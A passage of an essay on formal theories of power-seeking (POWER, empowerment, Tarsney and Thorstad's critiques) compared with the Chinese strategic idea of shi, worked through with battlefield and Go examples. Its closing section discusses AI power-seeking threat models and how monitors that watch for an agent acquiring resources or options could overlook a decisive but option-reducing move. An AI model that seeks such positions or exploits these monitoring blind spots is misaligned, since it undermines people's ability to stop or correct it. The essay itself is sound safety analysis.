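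Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. In the four-outcome case, the proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a 1/2 chance, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first position, because it is then certain to be content, whereas the second gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that is content with only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Goals of either kind can be distributed without favoring any outcome, so neutrality between outcomes does not settle which position has more power. POWER can rank any two positions only because whoever calculates it has already chosen a distribution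 of goals.

The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, which would attract almost every agent that could easily get it. Tarsney expects the thesis to be much less informative about a world like the present one, where even the strongest agents cannot hope for that much power. He also answers the point about "more likely" and "likely" by arguing that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

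### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a revised version of *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad objects to this way of counting. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of linked states that the agent can never leave. There it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the earlier example, "off" got the highest reward in a third of the reassignments. If eight dream states replace it, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in eight cases out of ten, so most goals now favour entering Dreamland.

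If the counting argument is sound, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it fails because any sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much the same, then counting states also failed to show that agents would avoid being off. This is the problem of the two cars again, with serious consequences. An advocate of POWER can reasonably reply that the rewards of the dream states should rise and fall together, but then the conclusion depends on a judgement about similarity, not on the number of states.

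Thorstad also denies that we can learn much about real agents by reassigning their goals. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could not easily have valued robbing her instead, even though it is easy to swap the values of the two outcomes on paper. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes does not make that person more likely to commit one. Thorstad expects training to shape an AI's goals in a similar way. Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

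Thorstad offers some evidence that training works. Asked to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as fast as possible, the language model GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence because, as Turner points out in the dissertation, an AI may know what people want and still not do it. But Thorstad is right that the share of reassignments that favour an action is not the probability that a trained agent will take it.

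A gap remains between seeking some power and seeking enough to disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. An agent can also have a great deal of POWER and use it for benign ends, such as saving whales.

### When someone else is playing

The basic definition of POWER has one agent and treats anyone else as part of the environment. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) extended it to two agents, a human and an AI, in *Instrumental convergence* and its companion posts. The simulated human first learns the best plan for each possible goal in a world where the AI moves at random. The AI, which is assumed to learn much faster than the human, then learns its best reply while the human's plans stay fixed. Averaging over many pairs of goals gives the POWER of each agent in every joint position.

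The experiment placed a human agent and an AI agent on a grid of nine squares. They could share a square, so there were 81 joint positions. When the two always had identical goals, the human's POWER was higher if the AI stood in the centre, where it had the most moves. It was even slightly higher with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914). When their goals were unrelated, the human had more POWER with the AI in a corner. Positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, with a correlation of about −0.5. On average, this conflict disappeared only when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2. In *Summary of the sequence*, Harris calls the results direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence.

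The conflict was partly built into the experiment's design. Each goal gave a separate random reward to every joint position, so each agent's reward depended as much on the other's position as on its own. The agents could walk through each other, so they would not have come into conflict if each one's reward had depended only on its own position.

Tarsney leaves open when one agent's gain in power is another's loss. If friends sharing a pizza would each accept whatever toppings anyone suggests, each has absolute power over the order. They can't all have that power once they want different toppings and stop giving way.

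Multi-agent POWER is least useful for a contest between equals, such as a game of chess or Go. The human in the model never adapts to the AI, whereas a good chess player responds to every move. Pieces in the centre of the board let a player respond to more of what the opponent might do, but both players have aimed to win from the start, so averaging over many other goals would not show which of them has the better position.

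## Is shi a distinct kind of power?

An army that wants only to win has little use for an average over many goals. An invented example shows how badly its general could go wrong by relying on such an average or on a count of options.

### The plain and the slope

Suppose an army on an open plain can march to any of five places or attack a nearby enemy with a 0.3 chance of victory. On a slope above the enemy, the same army could only withdraw to a sixth place or attack, but its attack would have a 0.9 chance of victory. The army has six options on the plain and two on the slope, so the plain ranks much higher by number of options.

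Empowerment also ranks the plain above the slope. Anyone who sees where the army goes, or sees it win or lose a battle, can tell which option it chose, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of options. This is 2.6 bits on the plain and 1 bit on the slope, and would be the same even if an attack from the slope were certain to succeed.

When we average over goals, the result depends on how many of the goals require victory. Suppose that a share p of them want victory and nothing else, and give it a value of 1. The rest care only about the places, and give each one an independent random value between 0 and 1. An army with a goal of this second kind goes to the best place it can reach, which is worth 5/6 on average if it has five to choose from and 1/2 if it has one. The average scores are:

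Plain: 0.3p + (5/6)(1 − p)

Slope: 0.9p + (1/2)(1 − p)

The two scores are equal when p, the share of goals that require victory, is 5/14, or about 0.36. The plain scores higher below that value, and the slope scores higher above it.

| Measure | Plain | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Option count | 6 | 2 |
| Empowerment | 2.6 bits | 1 bit |
| Average score if 10% of goals need victory | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Average score if 50% of goals need victory | 0.57 | 0.70 |
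| Chance of victory if the army always attacks | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Chance of victory if the army chooses at random | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Counting the goals that favour each position gives a slightly different threshold. The sixth place is best for one in six of the goals that depend on place, so the slope suits a majority of goals only when p is above 0.4. If p is 0.38, the slope has the higher average, although the plain is better for most goals. Turner and colleagues attribute such mismatches to POWER being a mean, while the share of goals that favour an action behaves more like a median.

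The mathematics doesn't determine p. If we treat victory as one more outcome with a random value, and defeat as worth nothing, the plain scores 0.83 and the slope 0.64. We know p is close to 1 in a war because we know the purpose of an army.

One of Tarsney's definitions of power also ranks the plain above the slope. It compares the gambles open to an agent and allows us to rename their outcomes. An army on the plain could roll dice to decide where to march, going to one place with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1. If we rename those places "victory" and "defeat", this gamble is identical to an attack from the slope. A third place can stand for the withdrawal, so the plain offers every gamble the slope does and more. Renaming makes sense when nobody knows what the agent wants, but a general knows which outcome he wants.

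Tarsney also mentions a measure that takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent can give it, and averages these probabilities. The plain scores 0.98 and the slope 0.75. Neither score would change if the chance of victory did, because a higher chance of winning means an equally lower chance of losing, and the measure gives equal weight to the ability to win and the ability to lose.

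### A poor general on good ground

Suppose the general can't tell good options from bad ones and chooses at random. On the plain he attacks one time in six, so he wins 5 per cent of the time. On the slope he attacks half the time and wins 45 per cent of the time. That is better than the 30 per cent a perfect general could achieve on the plain by always attacking. This fits Master Sun's advice to seek victory from shi and not to demand it of individuals.

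Part of the advantage comes from having fewer options. The general on the slope is three times as likely to choose the attack, and the attack is three times as likely to succeed. The first factor depends on how we count the options. If five roads led down from the slope and we counted each as a separate withdrawal, he would attack one time in six and win with probability 0.15. He would still do three times as well as a random general on the plain, but no longer better than a perfect one.

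The example also goes further than Master Sun, who still expects the general to choose well. A more realistic general might make the right choice half the time and choose at random otherwise. He would win with probability 0.175 on the plain and 0.675 on the slope.

The basic definition of POWER assumes perfect play, so it cannot measure this benefit, but the version for imperfect planners can measure some of it.

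Arrangement can also help people without removing any of their options. Cheng sees something like shi in "nudging", which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend as policy. An employer who enrols workers in a pension unless they opt out gives them the same two choices as one who asks them to opt in, but more of the first employer's workers end up saving. Cheng notes that Thaler and Sunstein worry less about whether nudging works than about whether a government that nudges its citizens is treating them like children.

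### The enemy's part in it

The 0.9 in the example depends on the enemy as well as the slope. It would fall if the enemy dug in, received reinforcements or occupied higher ground. Jacob Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, extended POWER to account for opponents by applying it to games in which every player has goals. In his version, a player's power is the best result the player could expect, averaged over possible goals, given what the others are doing.

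Stavrianos proves that when the players' rewards in a game always add up to the same total, their powers add up to at least that total. The two sums are equal only when every player is already making the best reply to the others. In a chess game between two beginners, for example, both have the power to win, because either could exploit the other's mistakes.

The earlier example of the city (worth 2) and the granary (worth 1) illustrates this, if the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the attacker always goes for the city while the defender always guards the granary, the attacker has the power to gain 2, and the defender has the power to lose nothing, since he could move his men to the city. Their powers add up to 2, although their gains and losses always add up to zero. If both choose at random in the best proportions, the attacker can expect 2/3 and the defender −2/3, so their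 powers also add up to zero.

This is close to the remark in chapter 4 that a general can secure himself against defeat but must wait for the enemy to provide an opening. Much of Qi's shi at Maling was power of this kind. Pang Juan gave it to Qi by hurrying and could have taken it back by stopping. So formal measures can take account of an opponent.

Stavrianos holds the other players' strategies fixed when he calculates a player's power. But Master Sun's general also uses bait and false appearances to change what the enemy does, so a fuller model would have to include how the enemy forms his beliefs.

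### For one purpose, and for use

The slope is a poor place for an army that wants to reach a distant market or go home. Money and good roads help with many more aims, so they are better examples of what POWER measures. This contrast applies more to a general's shi than to a ruler's, because a throne can help with almost any aim. Han Fei's shi is therefore closer to POWER than Master Sun's.

An attack also uses up the advantage of the slope, because the army ends the day in the valley whether it wins or loses. Similarly, an army that marches from the plain to one place gives up its other four options, at least for a while. An agent that tried to keep as many options as possible would put off any irreversible choice, but a general on a slope shouldn't wait too long, because his men will get hungry and the enemy may leave.

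### Is it just the value of a position?

A defender of the formal measures could reply that shi is the value of a position for one fixed goal. Turner and colleagues' definition allows any distribution of goals, including one that contains a single goal. They note that for any state, even one in which the agent is shut down, some choice of goal gives that state the most POWER. If victory is the only goal, the plain has a POWER of 0.3 and the slope 0.9. On this view, shi is POWER over a narrow set of goals, and it looked different only because the earlier averages included goals that no army has.

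The reply can also account for most of the other differences. We can include the enemy's strategy in the description of the situation and calculate the value for a general of ordinary skill instead of a perfect one. The fact that using shi depletes it then means only that the value changes when the position does.

This is mostly right, and it is hard to argue from here that shi is a force formal theory cannot describe. But the value doesn't show where the advantage comes from. An army with overwhelming numbers might also have a 0.9 chance of victory on level ground, and Master Sun would attribute that mainly to xing. To separate shi from xing, we could subtract the value the same army would have elsewhere. The slope then contributes 0.6, the difference between 0.9 and 0.3. This works for ground but not so well for morale, since soldiers who have lost their courage are arguably no longer the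 same army.

The value also doesn't distinguish an advantage that is still available from one that the general has already used. Before the attack, the position on the slope has a value of 0.9. Afterwards, the value is 1 if the army has won and 0 if it has lost, so the expected value is still 0.9 even though the shi is gone. A general who has won has the highest possible value but may have no shi left to release.

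Finally, two positions with the same value under perfect play may demand very different amounts of skill. Suppose perfect play guarantees victory from both, but one requires a single correct decision and the other requires ten in a row. A general who gets each decision right 90 per cent of the time will win from the first with probability 0.9 and from the second with probability 0.35. The difference appears if we calculate each position's value for that general, but not if we calculate it for a perfect player. Shi therefore seems to describe how a position gets its value for a particular purpose and how easily someone can realise that value, which would take several numbers to express.

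### Equal moves in Go

Go, which Lai recommended to American officers as a way to learn shi, is a good second case because its players have almost the same options. They take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by filling the last empty point beside it.

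*Derived metrics for the game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) lists only three kinds of illegal move. A player may not play on an occupied point, make a suicidal move that leaves his own stones with no empty point beside them, or immediately retake a stone if that repeats the previous position. After 100 moves without a capture, 261 points are empty, and with few exceptions either player could play on any of them. Yet one player may be so far ahead that the result is practically settled. As the game continues, both players run out of moves at about the same rate, while the leader's chance of winning rises towards certainty.

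One could keep the link between power and options by counting the results a player can force instead of the moves he can make. With perfect play, the leader can force a win and the opponent cannot, so the leader has one such option and the opponent has none. This gives the right answer, but only because it counts nothing except winning, which makes it again a measure of the position's value for a fixed goal.

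### Influence and territory

Go players distinguish territory from influence. Territory consists of the points a player has securely surrounded, which count towards the final score. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes influence as the effect that stones have on the area around them. A wall of stones facing the centre may not surround anything, but it helps its owner in any nearby fight, because his stones can connect to it and his opponent's have less room to escape. Chinese players call this outside influence waishi 外勢, written with the same character, shi 勢, that Master Sun uses.

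Baker and Fan quote a Go saying about how far from the edge to play. Stones on the fourth line bring influence and stones on the third line bring territory, but on the second line "there is only defeat". The third line offers a small, certain gain now, and the fourth offers a larger, uncertain one later. Influence is worth nothing at the end of the game if the player never uses it.

Influence has no exact measure, so players used to judge it by experience. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, did not need a separate estimate of influence. Its value network, a neural network, evaluated the whole position as a single number. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) explains that this number was the estimated chance of winning with a komi of 7.5, the number of points White receives for moving second.

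AlphaGo thus calculated the value of a position for one precisely defined goal. The definition matters because a seven-point lead on the board for Black is a half-point loss with a komi of 7.5 and a half-point win with a komi of 6.5. The 2017 paper proposes a network that gives a separate value for each of several komi. The best estimate of a position's worth can therefore depend on the komi as well as on where the stones are.

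*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a later program, KataGo, that also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point. For example, it may predict that an empty point in front of a strong black wall will probably be Black's. These ownership predictions map some of what players call influence.

A Go player can be ahead on expected score and still be likely to lose. If Black has an 80 per cent chance of losing by one point and a 20 per cent chance of capturing a large group and winning by 30, Black's expected lead is 5.2 points. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen add that a mistake that loses one point may reduce the chance of winning by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 near the end. AlphaGo maximized only its chance of winning, so it sometimes played slack moves when it was safely ahead, and people at first took them for mistakes.

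### What remains unsettled

A measure called "tension" comes closer to capturing the potential that the chance of winning leaves out. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) treat the groups and contested areas on the board as a network. They add a stone at a random empty point, see how KataGo's predictions of ownership change, and repeat this many times. If the predictions for two groups tend to change together, the groups are strongly linked. Tension is high when many links are strong, so that a single move can affect several groups at once.

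Tension rises during the opening, peaks in the middle of the game and falls as the groups become settled. It depends little on who is ahead. A player can therefore have a 90 per cent chance of winning either because little remains to be decided or because he is well placed in several unfinished fights. A general would say the player has much shi only in the second case.

Tension belongs to the whole board and not to either player, so it isn't shi. For most of the game, random play produces the most tension, and beginners produce more than masters. An army in disorder also leaves much unsettled but gains no advantage from it.

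Cerioli and colleagues also find that human players make more and more errors in balanced positions as the middle of the game goes on, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. A program's estimate of a position may therefore be a poor guide for a person who cannot find the moves it depends on. An amateur might do better from a simple position with a slightly lower estimate.

### What the machines changed

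Strong Go programs led players to reconsider what outside influence is worth. A stone on the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both nearby edges, leaves room for an opponent to invade the corner at the 3-3 point. The invader gains the corner, but in the textbook sequence the other player gets a strong wall facing the rest of the board. Professionals used to think this exchange was bad for the invader early in the game.

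AlphaGo invaded anyway, and left out the last few moves of the textbook sequence. Michael Redmond, a professional commenting for the American Go Association, says it played an early 3-3 invasion in only two games of a 60-game series, but about 40 times in a later series of 50. Baker and Fan explain that leaving out those moves makes the corner slightly less secure but gives the opponent only moderate influence. The invader can still save the stones by escaping along the side or by finishing the sequence later. If the opponent prevents one, the invader can use the other.

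Options matter here, but not in proportion to their number. A second way to save a group can decide whether it survives, while a third may add almost nothing. The two ways also have to be independent, because if a single move blocks both, the player is no better off than with one.

AlphaGo also changed a complicated corner sequence called the Magic Sword. In its version, White gives up access to the outside in return for territory, and Black gets a wall that most players would have thought too powerful. White then plays near the wall, which may become a target if Black doesn't reinforce it. The European Go Federation's *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* describes a similar problem in a game between the professionals Ke Jie and Li Qincheng. A wall is most useful when there is something nearby to attack, but Black eventually had no better use for a strong position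 than to surround territory with it. White reduced that territory and won.

The programs still sometimes play for influence. In one of Baker and Fan's examples, White holds three corners and AlphaGo, as Black, has little secure territory but influence across the whole board. In another, AlphaGo plays six stones along the despised second line, which gains only four points of territory and makes White stronger. These stones keep White's apart, and AlphaGo then gradually wears down White's influence from both ends. A wall's value depends on what surrounds it, much as Master Sun says an army has no constant shi.

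How much of this human players adopted is less clear. *PGD* (2022), a study of professional games, finds that players chose the programs' preferred moves much more often after 2016, especially in the first 50 moves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) uses a program to rate more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, and finds that decision quality improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. These results partly measure the same change, because players who imitate programs will score well when a program rates their moves.

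Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, finds only a modest and brief disturbance in openings. But Beheim mainly counts the first two moves, and the 3-3 invasion comes later. Cerioli and colleagues find that the tension in professional games began to rise faster after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed above its old level. AlphaGo therefore probably strengthened a change already under way. Players now leave more of the board unsettled, but that doesn't show that they value outside walls more.

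### Decisive positions and AI

The slope and the Go board show that an agent can gain a decisive position without gaining options. The same could happen with an AI system. Suppose an AI is one of five reviewers who approve or reject proposals by majority vote, and each of the other four is equally likely to vote either way. The AI's vote decides the outcome only when the others split evenly, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time. If its operators then make it the only reviewer, it still has the same two options, but its vote decides every case.

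This change would not alter an option count, but it raises the AI's empowerment from about 0.1 bits to 1 bit. If the AI's goals give approval and rejection independent random values between 0 and 1, its POWER also rises, from 0.56 to 0.67. A safety test should therefore at least consider how likely each action is to affect the result.

The slope is harder to detect because moving there reduces the army's empowerment. This matters for proposals to test AI using empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates empowerment from records of what AI agents write and do. It finds that empowerment correlates strongly with performance on tasks such as browsing the web, and suggests using high-empowerment actions to identify pivotal moments when monitoring an agent.

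One of their test cases is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs of different sizes between three rods. Empowerment is higher when the discs are spread out than when they are all on one rod, but the usual goal is to finish with them all on one rod. The solved position allows two legal moves, while most other positions allow three, so solving the puzzle leaves the player with fewer options than he had on the way.

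Song and colleagues also measure how much information an agent's actual choices provide about what happens later, rather than how much its best possible choices could provide. An army that always attacked from the slope would score zero, because its choice would never vary. The agents in their experiments pursue many different goals, so their choices vary. An agent with one fixed goal might not vary its action when that action mattered most.

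An agent that Tarsney calls "hard to please" likes few outcomes. If victory were one of them, the agent would have a reason to give up other options and would choose the slope. Someone who watched only for an agent acquiring money, computers or permissions could then overlook a more dangerous move.

But this also weakens the general argument that AI will seek power. A slope above one enemy helps defeat that enemy, so agents with different goals have less reason to want it than to want money. Thorstad reports Gallow's related point that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with. If the danger lies in particular positions short of nearly absolute power, we need to know more about an agent's goal and circumstances than we can learn from theorems about most goals.

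The change may be easier to see from the enemy's side. When the army moves from the plain to the slope, the enemy's chance of surviving an attack drops from 0.7 to 0.1, whatever happens to the army's own options. Turner and colleagues mention earlier work on games between a human and an AI, in which an AI that minimised the human's empowerment behaved like an adversary and one that maximised it was helpful. A safety test could similarly estimate how likely people would be to stop or correct an AI after it had taken a given step. That would require forecasting how people would respond, which is much harder than listing what the AI is allowed to do.
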